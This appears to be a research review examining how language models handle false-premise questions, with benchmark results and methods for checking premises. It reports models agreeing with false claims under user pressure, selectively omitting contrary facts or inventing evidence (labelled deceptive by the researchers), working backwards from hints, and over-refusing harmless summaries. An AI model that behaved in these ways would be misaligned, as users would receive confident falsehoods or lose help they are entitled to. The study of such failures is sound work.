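The wording affected true claims as well. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 80.3% of them in neutral queries and 91.4% under a writing demand, and the other five models also agreed more often. Stronger wording therefore makes a model more likely to agree whether the user is right or wrong. This is consistent with accommodation, but the wording doesn't isolate agreement with the *user*, because "widely accepted" and "credible sources" both appeal to outside authority, which Kumar and Chopra found to have an effect of its own.

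The writing demand tests something different, because a user who orders a report confirming a claim has asked for one-sided text. A model might supply it as it would write one side of a debate, though the result is still misleading if the user believes it. The unequivocal level is probably the better guide for a question like the one about Ginsburg, which asks for an explanation rather than advocacy.

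Reasoning helped most where the pressure to accept the premise was greatest. It cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures by 1.1 points on neutral queries and 13.5 points on writing demands, and the gain was also larger on writing demands for every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning seems to help models resist the wording of a query, though far from completely. If it mainly helped them recall facts, we would expect a clear gain on neutral queries too.

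Reasoning improved accuracy in both models, but in different ways. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B rejected 12.5 points more of the false claims, averaged over all levels, but agreed with 7 points fewer of the true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved mainly on true claims, gaining 12.4 points on those and only 1.6 on false ones.

### How a chain of reasoning ends in agreement

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, sampling 30 per model from each of the four levels above neutral. The written reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. In 82% of those uncertain responses, the model made small errors while collecting evidence for the claim, then built on them until it reached a coherent but false conclusion.

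In 43% of the 240 cases, the model presented evidence selectively, left out facts against the claim or misrepresented them. Sathyanathan and colleagues call this deceptive behaviour. The model invented evidence in around 12%, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or report.

When a model expresses doubt about a claim or leaves out a fact that contradicts it, missing knowledge is an unlikely reason for accepting the claim. The small errors are harder to classify, since a model might get a detail wrong because it never learned it or because it generated details to fit the claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined only failures, so we don't know how often the models expressed the same doubts and then rejected the claim.

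Anthropic found something similar inside Claude. When researchers gave it a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A false premise could serve as such a hint. Asked why Ginsburg dissented, a model can reason at length about her possible objections without considering whether she had any.

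Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that the usual training of reasoning models contributes to their accepting false premises, because it rewards reaching a single correct answer. In mathematics, a wrong step often leads to a visible contradiction, and the model can go back. A wrong date or vote usually produces no contradiction, so there is less to make the model reconsider it.

Reasoning also led the models to give fewer neutral responses. This is an improvement when the model is right, but when it is wrong, the user gets a confident confirmation instead of a hedge. The effect is clearest on claims that fact-checkers had rated as partly true, where a neutral response is correct. GPT-OSS 20B got 25.7% of these right without reasoning and 7.9% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 18.5% to 5.0%. The two Qwen models improved slightly, but from very low scores.

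### Why AbstentionBench points the other way

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises, while others lack necessary information, depend on opinion or have no known answer. The paper compares two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The table gives each model's average accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

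| Model | Accuracy | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, made from it | 80% | 43% |

The 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues report is the average of the falls of 20 and 28 percentage points. The reasoning models often filled in missing information. For example, when given a maths problem without the numbers needed to solve it, they might assume some and calculate an answer.

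When a model is asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, the benchmark counts both "Leopards don't have wings" and "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as abstention. Its results therefore can't show whether a model that abstained corrected the user.

The apparent conflict with Sathyanathan and colleagues has at least two likely sources. One is that they turned reasoning on or off in the same model, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with different training. The fall in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found could therefore come from what the extra training rewarded rather than from reasoning before an answer. However, they also raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. This made it more accurate on maths and science questions, but its abstention stayed flat on one set and fell on another. Changing the amount of reasoning in o1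 gave mixed results.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on the kind of question. When a maths problem lacks a number, the model can't recall it, and further reasoning gives it more chances to invent one. But when a question rests on a false premise about the world, reasoning may bring up the fact that contradicts it. This would explain why o1 beat GPT-4o on two of the benchmark's false-premise datasets, although GPT-4o abstained slightly more often overall (69% to 66%). It would also fit o1's first place in EchoMist.

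Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers cause the loss. They tracked a model through its training stages and found that abstention fell in the last one, reinforcement learning on maths problems and other tasks with checkable results. But the average fell only from 53% to 51% in an 8-billion-parameter version and from 67% to 66% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The effect of that stage alone is too small to explain a drop of 20 points or more.

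The reasoning models also expressed doubt in their working and then gave definite answers, much like those in the 240 failures. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models detect internally whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. Wagner's probes gave similar evidence, detecting some false premises that the models' replies missed. The chatbots in the BBC news test often flagged a mistake in writing and still chose the wrong option.

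If the signal is there, an instruction might be enough to bring it out. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing when a model should abstain, and it raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models with no significant loss of precision. This is more encouraging than Wagner's result, where a similar instruction also caused many false challenges on Reddit questions. Many of AbstentionBench's questions, like the one about winged leopards, are easier to recognise as faulty than Reddit questions, which can look the same with or without a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that their prompt fixes the underlying problem.

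## What do factuality benchmarks measure, and what do false-premise benchmarks add?

Developers choose between models, and between methods for reducing hallucination, largely by benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers. If none of the questions has a false premise, the score can't show how a model handles one like "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?", when in fact she joined the majority. The best-known factuality benchmarks consist mostly of questions without false premises. Other benchmarks focus on false premises, but they reward such different responses that a model can do well on one and badly on another.

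### SimpleQA and the trouble with grading corrections

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about facts such as names and dates. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% at the time. According to *HalluLens*, each question must have a single answer that doesn't change over time, and must have been answerable in 2023. The Ginsburg question doesn't meet these criteria.

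In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models they tested, at 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Both versions grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model attempts a of the N questions and gets c right, its score is

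F1 = 2c / (N + a)

F1 is the harmonic mean of c/N, the share of all questions that the model gets right, and c/a, the share of its attempts that are right. One more guess raises the score if its chance of being right is above F1/2, so a model with a score of 55.6% gains by guessing whenever it is more than about 28% sure. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, F1 discourages the least likely guesses, but its threshold is far below the 75% in Kalai and colleagues' example.

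A question with a false premise could fit this format if its reference answer were "She did not dissent". But the grader is a language model, and it might grade corrections inconsistently. Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each response ten times, then read the responses it graded least consistently. Some of these gave the right answer but also corrected an assumption in the question. When asked who was governor of Assam from February to May 1949, a model gave the expected name, Sri Prakasa, but added that he had served until May 1950. The grader marked this response correct in some runs but not in others.

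The grader also gave varying grades when models doubted things that exist. One question asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, and the model replied that it couldn't find such a player and that he might not be known mainly for football. The grader was inconsistent about whether this reply counted as an attempt. If it doesn't, doubting a true premise is penalized no more than saying "I don't know". SimpleQA's grading can therefore be lenient towards models that wrongly challenge a premise, even though nearly all its questions should have true premises.

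### Omniscience, FACTS and OpenAI's published rates

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers more heavily. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at its launch, 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so GPT-5 answered about 0.81 × 61 = 49% of all questions wrongly, and Grok 4 about 39%. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, GPT-5 scores about −10 per 100 questions and Grok 4 about 0. Only three frontier models scored above 0 on the benchmark's own index.

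This kind of scoring rewards abstention, but factual knowledge tests normally ask questions that have answers. A model that abstains well on those questions may still miss false premises. In Wagner's test on CREPE, false premises barely affected the models' confidence.

FACTS Parametric, one of four tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), asks for facts that many users have shown an interest in, and Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer. No Wikipedia article can support a reason for a dissent that Ginsburg never wrote, so this rule excludes a question asking for one unless the reference answer corrects the premise. The paper's examples, such as the capital of France, have ordinary answers rather than corrections.

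A response that corrects a false premise is more likely to pass a test of groundedness. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes one in which the model gets a long document and a request, and must answer accurately from the document. If a user asks why Ginsburg dissented in a case and the document lists her with the majority, "She did not dissent" is grounded. However, the response must also follow the user's request, and a strict grader could fail this one because it doesn't give a reason.

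When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lowered the rates after publication, in Sol's case to 9.4%, and later restored the original figures. Whichever figures are right, a single rate can't show whether a model corrects false premises or is just better at recalling dates.

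### Real mistakes and invented ones

The false premises in CREPE are mistakes that people actually made. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *MultiHoax*, give the example "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Power plants don't store current. CREPE includes a written correction for each false presupposition, so a grader can check whether a response identifies the right mistake. It also includes questions with sound premises, so it can measure whether a model wrongly challenges them. Shafiei and colleagues mainly object that the questions are largely limited to science and technology.

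(QA)², a 2023 benchmark, also uses questions that people really asked, taken from search queries, such as when season 5 of the cartoon *Steven Universe* is coming to Hulu. Shafiei and colleagues point out that a premise like this can be false one year and true the next, so a grader needs to know when the question was asked. FreshQA, also from 2023, includes facts that change and mixes sound questions with false-premise ones. A response gets credit for a false-premise question only if it points out that the premise is false. Unless researchers report results on those questions separately, readers can't tell how much they contribute to the overall FreshQA score.

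Other researchers create the false premises themselves. FalseQA contains questions such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Shafiei and colleagues say that recent models handle these easily, but hardly anyone would ask them in earnest. KG-FPQ produces subtler errors by altering entries in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Do and colleagues made their IRB questions in much the same way, by changing a date or a surname in a sound question.

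MultiHoax has 700 questions that take more than one step to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku extracted facts from Wikipedia pages and drafted questions, and an expert checked them and selected ten for each combination of seven countries and ten subjects. Every question has three plausible wrong answers and the option "I do not know", which is always the correct choice. Shafiei and colleagues tested six models, and all performed poorly.

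One MultiHoax question asks who volunteered in the Illinois Militia during the Black Hawk War, saw lots of combat, and later became one of the assassinated US presidents. The question clearly refers to Abraham Lincoln, who served but saw no combat. A helpful reply would name Lincoln and correct the detail, but the options don't allow it. To score, a model must claim ignorance, whether it has accurate information about Lincoln's record or no information about the war at all. The news test by Suzgun and colleagues had the same weakness in its question about Jesse Jackson Jr.

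### Cancer-Myth and the selection of hard questions

In Zhu, Chen and colleagues' *Cancer-Myth*, three cancer physicians first reviewed models' answers to questions from real patients. The answers were generally accurate but often failed to correct a patient's false presupposition. (An invented example is a patient who asks how to prepare for hospice care in the false belief that stage IV cancer can never be treated.) Zhu and colleagues then built a set of 585 questions with false presuppositions, and experts checked each one. None of the frontier models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43% of the false presuppositions. These are 2025 models, so the models of late 2026 may do better.

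The set is also adversarial, meaning that its makers sought out questions that models get wrong. This lowers scores by an amount that is hard to know from outside, but SimpleQA Verified gives an example. In the last step of building it, Haas and colleagues removed 73 of 1,073 questions because leading models all answered them correctly. That lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6 without any change in the model. If the model had answered 58.4% of the 1,073 questions correctly, or about 627, losing 73 would leave 554 out of 1,000, or 55.4%, close to the published score.

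Selection can also change how models compare. Suppose models A and B each correct 70% of 1,000 false premises. Both fail on 150 of them, and each fails on another 150 that the other corrects. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 300 questions that A failed on, A scores 0% (assuming it gives the same answers again) and B scores 50%, though they did equally well on the full set. A model used to select the questions is therefore at a disadvantage against one that was not.

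Cancer-Myth's 43% shows that the models failed on many mistakes that physicians considered real, which matters because some patients will make them. It doesn't show that a chatbot leaves most patients' mistakes uncorrected.

Zhu and colleagues also included 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contain no false presupposition. These showed that an optimised prompt, which raised the correction rate for false presuppositions to 80%, also led the models to find fault with 41% of the sound questions.

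### Concepts that do not exist

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they made "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule", then combined it with "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". They kept a concept only if its name never appeared in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

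The questions are about whether the concept exists, what it means, when it originated or where it was discovered. A judge model classifies each response by whether it abstains, and all other responses count as hallucinations. The table gives percentage hallucination rates for a sample of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
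| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |

GPT-OSS hardly ever claimed that invented terms existed when asked directly, but it made up a place of discovery for nearly three quarters of them. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between direct questions and embedded falsehoods on EchoMist. Factors other than presupposition also matter, since Llama did better on "when" and "where" questions than on the direct question. Jung and Gonen suggest that asking for a date or place limits what a model can plausibly write, whereas almost any text can pass as a meaning.

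More capable models didn't consistently hallucinate less. Within the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell with size up to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, hallucinated on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general model it was built on. MedGemma 4B's rate on questions about invented medical terms was roughly half its base model's.

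Jung and Gonen treat any information about a non-existent concept as a hallucination, which is too strict for some of their examples. "Levamisole dermatitis" is one of their invented terms, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis means inflamed skin. A model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug has interpreted it sensibly, as Google's AI Overviews sometimes did with invented sayings. The model would be wrong if it presented the phrase as an established diagnosis.

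The rule is too generous in other cases. A response that says a concept has no known date counts as an abstention, so it would not lower a model's score, even though it implies that the concept exists. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions closely and found that 11 contained false information about related things, which would not lower the score either.

Llama 3.1 8B had one of the lowest hallucination rates overall, 7.3%, but it also abstained relatively often on common, real concepts. Jung and Gonen added real concepts to their comparison to check for this. Models' abstention rates on invented concepts correlated strongly with their rates on rare real concepts (0.76) but only weakly with their rates on common ones (0.32). PhantomBench is therefore useful for studying how models handle unfamiliar names, but less informative about the Ginsburg question, where every name is familiar.

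When Jung and Gonen tried some commercial chatbots, they noticed that web search often helped the chatbots abstain on these concepts, probably because a search for an invented term returns no matches. A search on the Ginsburg question would lack that cue.

### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench consists of nonsensical questions written in real technical vocabulary. Its second version has 100 questions across software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, three model judges grade each response. Green means the model clearly rejected the question, amber that it raised some doubts but still went along with the premise, and red that it answered as if nothing were wrong. The table shows the percentage of green responses for some of the 88 configurations tested by early 2026.

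| Model | Clear rejection |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 78 |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 12 |

With 100 questions, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain, but the top models clearly score higher than the bottom ones. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100. Claude's lead could in principle partly reflect a greater readiness to dispute sound questions too.

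The grading rule also mixes two things, noticing the nonsense and refusing to work with it. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an online critique without peer review, describes a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash said that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the answer the lowest grade. That seems fair from the point of view of the user, who is left with a method for measuring something that doesn't exist, but it doesn't mean the model noticed nothing.

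Such cases seem fairly rare. Ashita Orbis searched 3,242 red responses for phrases that explicitly flag a problem and found them in 194, or 6%. Pattern matching will miss some wordings, but the figure suggests that most red grades reflect real acceptance of the premise.

Judge bias doesn't explain Claude's lead either. The GPT judge rated OpenAI's models more favourably than the other two judges did, but the Claude judge rated Claude slightly less favourably than the others did.

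Arena reports that more reasoning doesn't reliably improve scores and often lowers them, which resembles AbstentionBench's result. According to the critique, this is an artefact of the grading, because the rubric penalises a response in which the answer outweighs the objection, and reasoning made Claude's responses a little shorter but other models' responses longer. Length probably plays a part, but in the critique's own example, reasoning made the reply worse regardless of length. Gemini 3 Pro began by rejecting the effect the question asked about when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and put together an answer.

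### Do the same models do well on different tests?

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations. In one, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the model's data about the books doesn't include type size. The model should say that this information is missing instead of inventing it. Three model judges record whether the response detects the fault and identifies its cause, and how well it deals with the problem. Three of the 11 models, or close versions of them, also appear on BullshitBench, which allows a comparison between the two benchmarks.

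| Model | BullshitBench, clear rejection (%) | RPCBench, fault detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 78 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 60.0 |

The models' scores differ by 54 points on one test but only 2 on the other, where their order is reversed. This must be partly because the tasks differ. A model can reject "fiduciary intensity" from the wording alone, but to notice the missing type size it has to compare the request with the data. Many of the faulty requests in RPCBench are too vague or ask for something the system isn't allowed to do, rather than resting on a false premise. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also helped write the questions, which could have raised or lowered Gemini's score.

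RPCBench grades whether a model detects a fault separately from what it does next. The better models usually identified a fault's cause once they had detected the fault. GPT-5.5 detected 59.6% of the faults and scored 0.92 out of 1 for explaining the ones it detected. Chen and colleagues therefore see detection as the main bottleneck.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro flagged the altered details about equally often in the news test run by Suzgun and colleagues, but scored 79 and 48 respectively on BullshitBench. A model's result on one false-premise benchmark is evidence about how it handles that type of premise, but much weaker evidence about how it handles others.

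Results on ordinary factual questions carry over to false-premise questions even less reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified in 2025, ahead of Claude Opus 4, but rejected only 20% of BullshitBench's questions, less than half as many as Claude Opus 4.1, the next version. This comparison uses slightly different versions of Opus, and the two tests are very different. A better one would ask the same models both kinds of question in a single study.

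### An audit of an on-device model

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, compared Apple's on-device model with three other small models on general-knowledge questions and on 110 false-premise questions, some of which asked about things that don't exist. Apple's model has roughly 3 billion parameters, and developers can build it into their apps. The table gives the percentage of responses that were wrong or accepted the false premise despite a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

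| Questions | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 67.9 | 66.0 | 35.7 | 54.3 |
| False premise | 69.1 | 26.4 | 12.7 | 7.3 |

Apple's model abstained on or challenged the other 30.9% of the false-premise questions. It wrongly declined only one of 150 sound questions (0.7%), so it wasn't correcting false premises by challenging questions indiscriminately. But it was overcautious on a different task, refusing to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts that the other models all summarised.

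The grader checks each response against a list of phrases that decline a question or dispute its premise. It therefore gives "I don't know" the same credit as a full correction, and could miss a correction that is worded unusually. It also counts an error only when the model states high enough confidence, which probably exaggerates the gap between the models. Apple's model stated a confidence of about 99 for nearly everything, so almost all its errors counted, whereas accepting a false premise with a confidence of 70 would not count as a failure.

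Users have little chance of spotting these errors themselves. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features visible to users, such as length, hedging and stated confidence, and it separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. Sampling several answers and abstaining when they disagreed worked much better, cutting confident acceptance of false premises from 75% to 3% in a further test. As with Wagner's invented countries, the signal may be weaker when a false premise concerns familiar people and events.

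Apple's model and Gemma were 2 points apart on general knowledge but 43 points apart on false premises. The ranking of Llama and Ministral reversed, with Llama making far fewer confident errors on general knowledge and Ministral accepting fewer false premises.

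## What happens when a method checks the premise directly?

Most methods for reducing hallucination catch a false premise only when it affects something else they measure, such as a claim in the answer or the model's confidence. A smaller group looks for premises in the question itself and tests them. Given "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?", such a method should find that she did not dissent before the model offers a reason. It should also accept the premise of "Why did Chief Justice Roberts dissent in *Obergefell*?", because he did. Several of these methods have brought large gains on false-premise questions, but their developers often paid less attention to questions whose premises are true.

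### Extract, check, answer

In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues set out the procedure that most later methods follow:

1. Extract the presuppositions from the question.
2. Check each presupposition against a source.
3. Answer the question if they all pass. Otherwise, tell the user which one failed.

For the first step, they wrote grammatical rules. These turn "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" into "some linguist invented the lightbulb", and "Ecuador's flag" into "Ecuador has a flag". The rules produced 162 presuppositions from 53 questions, and 83% of the presuppositions were valid. A typical mistake was to conclude from "bachelor's degree" that some bachelor has a degree. Language models have since made this step much easier. In a later test, 391 of the 395 presuppositions that GPT-4 extracted were correct.

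Checking the presuppositions was harder. The best checker compared each presupposition with a single Wikipedia article and was right 79% of the time, while a program that always gave the most common label would have been right 78% of the time. When Kim, Pavlick and colleagues fed the presuppositions and the results of the check into an existing question-answering system, its accuracy at recognising unanswerable questions rose only from 69.5% to 70.3%.

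For the Ginsburg question, the first step should produce the false presupposition "Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*" along with the question's true ones. The second step checks them all against an article about the case. If the article lists her with the majority, the false presupposition fails the check, and the third step completes a template: "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*."

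This cautious wording stays the same even when the article refutes the dissent, because the checker, like MiniCheck, has only the labels "verifiable" and "not verifiable".

Even the cautious reply is better than a bare refusal. Five raters compared possible replies to 100 unanswerable questions and preferred an explanation that named the unverified presupposition to the statement "This question is unanswerable." The researchers wrote those explanations by hand, so the result shows that people would like such a system but doesn't show that this one worked.

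The same steps should accept the premise that Roberts dissented. But if the checker misses the sentence that names him as a dissenter, the procedure will wrongly challenge the premise. How well the procedure handles questions with true premises therefore depends mostly on the second step.

### PreWoMe, statements and logical forms

In *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023), a language model carries out all three steps. The model lists the question's presuppositions, and the system adds one more, that the question has a single clear answer, so that it can also handle ambiguous questions. The model then writes feedback on whether any presupposition is false and an instruction for answering. For a question about the only Indian to win the Oscar for music, the instruction is to correct the assumption that there is only one. Finally, the model answers the question using the feedback and the instruction.

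PreWoMe raised GPT-4's ROUGE-L score on (QA)²'s false-premise questions from 22.8 to 28.3. ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so it measures the quality of a correction only indirectly. Omitting either the list of presuppositions or the feedback removed nearly all of the gain.

Han and colleagues also tested sound questions, taken from a biomedical set written by experts. GPT-4's score on these rose from 20.5 to 22.1. In its feedback, GPT-4 reported a false presupposition in 74.4% of the false-premise questions and only 6.6% of the sound ones. This large gap may partly reflect differences in subject and style, because the false-premise questions came from search queries. The weaker GPT-3.5 improved from 22.5 to 24.8 on false-premise questions but fell from 22.4 to 20.4 on sound ones.

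*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* describes a 2025 method by Wang and Blanco that first turns the question into a statement. The Ginsburg question might become "Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell* for some reason." A model then extracts the assumptions from this statement and checks them much as it would check the claims in an answer. This can catch a false premise that answer checking misses because the answer never repeats it. When there are no documents to check against, the model writes its own background passage. The passage might correctly say that Ginsburg joined the majority, or it might add details about a dissent that never happened.

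*Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns the question into a logical form, which names a relation and the things it connects. A question about whether a film received a nomination for Best Director becomes Nominated(film, Best Director). The system looks for the closest entry in a knowledge graph, and a language model judges whether that entry conflicts with the logical form. If it does, the system adds a note to the question saying that its premise is false. The model then answers.

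On KG-FPQ, the best version detected 94% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 1% of the other questions. When GPT-4o mini judged the questions without evidence, it detected 44% and wrongly flagged 27%. Qin and colleagues report an F1 of 97.1 for the best version, up from 59.7. The added note raised GPT-4o mini's share of correct answers from 83.8% to 92.4%, but so did a general warning on every question that it might contain a false premise. On the five other models, the targeted note beat the general warning by between 0.9 and 8.5 points.

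These questions don't presuppose the false claim, however. One asks whether Hercules is a cast member of *The Return of the King*, and "No" is a good answer. They therefore aren't false-premise questions as defined in *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023), the paper that introduced FalseQA. The results on KG-FPQ show that the method checks facts well when a graph contains them, but not whether it would find Dissented(Ginsburg, *Obergefell*) in a question that asks why she dissented. The note to the answering model also doesn't specify which part of the question is wrong.

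### Training on false premises and disabling attention heads

Developers can also fine-tune the model. *Won't Get Fooled Again*, by Hu and colleagues, reports that models usually have the knowledge that the sun has no eyes but still can't answer questions that assume it does. The team therefore fine-tuned models on FalseQA to bring this knowledge out. According to *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), the dataset has 4,730 questions. Half have false premises, and the other half are sound questions that follow the same templates, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising a style. Hu and colleagues also added sound questions from ARC-DA, a science dataset, to preserve the models' ability to answer ordinary questions.

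FAITH, a method by Yuan and colleagues, disables certain attention heads. To find the heads responsible for an error, the researchers take a question about the prize that Einstein supposedly won in 1920 and replace the year with "XX". They then run the original question with one head's output copied from the "XX" version. If the true year, 1921, becomes more likely, that head was contributing to the error. FAITH switches off the heads that most often contribute to errors, but only at the words that contain the false detail.

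Switching off five heads in the smaller of two Llama 2 models raised the share of replies with the true detail from 46.5% to 77.7% on questions about films and from 14.4% to 38.6% on questions about prizes. In the larger model, the share rose from 24.3% to 59.0% on films and from 4.8% to 24.3% on prizes. DoLa and inference-time intervention produced much smaller gains in the same test.

FAITH requires knowing where the false detail is. Yuan and colleagues knew because they had inserted it themselves. For the Ginsburg question, a system would first have to identify "dissent" as the suspect word, and it could then simply tell the user that the word was suspect. Applying FAITH to every detail in every question would avoid this problem, but it might also make the model ignore true details.

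### Scoring both kinds of question

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested these approaches on both sound and false-premise questions in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They used four benchmarks: (QA)², CREPE, Cancer-Myth and Syn-QA². Syn-QA² is built from Wikidata and includes a question about the year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and open models of around 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo and Qwen families.

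Gemini 3 Flash also graded the responses from 1 to 5. For a false-premise question, 1 means the response ignored or reinforced the mistake, and 5 means it corrected the mistake clearly and fully. For a sound question, 1 means the response wrongly claimed a premise was false, and 5 means it answered without doubting the question. On three of the benchmarks, the researchers compared these grades with those of three human annotators and found the model an acceptable substitute. They excluded Cancer-Myth because it requires medical expertise.

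Combining the two scores requires estimating how common false premises are. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 13% had a false premise. They contrast this with 21% in the work of Kim, Pavlick and colleagues and 25% in CREPE.

The 21% is the share of *unanswerable* questions in a set of Google searches that have a presupposition the linked article didn't verify. About half of the set is unanswerable, so these questions make up roughly 11% of the whole set, and *CREPE* points out that most of their unverified presuppositions aren't false. CREPE's own 25% comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations of things they don't understand, which may attract more mistaken questions than a general chatbot does.

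The 13% figure is uncertain. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the annotators agreed on only 85 of the 100 labels. They also discarded questions they couldn't judge without specialist knowledge, which may have removed some questions with false premises about medicine and law.

If V_F is the average score on false-premise questions and V_T the average on sound ones, the overall score is

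0.13 · V_F + 0.87 · V_T

The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's average scores on Cancer-Myth without documents, calculated from the published score distribution. The last two rows use GEPA, a technique in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best.

| Method | V_F | V_T | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Extract presuppositions and check them | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
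| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Turn the question into a statement | 4.37 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| First ask whether an assumption is false | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

Every method improved results on false-premise questions but worsened them on questions with sound premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found this trade-off in almost all their settings and concluded that direct answering scored best overall.

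The prompt tuned on both kinds of question is a partial exception. It scores about the same as direct answering here, and would score higher if slightly more than 12% of questions had a false premise. It did worse on Syn-QA², where it led Gemini to reject 28% of sound questions outright, compared with 8% when Gemini answered directly.

Asking first whether the question contains a false assumption gave the worst overall result in the table, because Gemini answered yes for almost every question. With web search, the same method earned full marks on 99% of sound questions but on only 28% of false-premise ones, almost exactly like direct answering. Search made Gemini less likely to challenge a question, but not much better at telling the two kinds apart.

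The drawback was smaller on (QA)². With all the documents available, extracting and checking presuppositions raised the share of false-premise questions on which Gemini earned full marks from 85% to 88%, but lowered the share for sound questions from 99% to 93%. On CREPE without documents, the share stayed at 70% for false-premise questions and fell from 100% to 93% for sound ones. When Gemini had four retrieved passages, though, its direct answers earned full marks on 51% of CREPE's false-premise questions, and checking the presuppositions raised this to 72%. Checking may therefore be more useful in systems where retrieved documents distract the model from the false premise.

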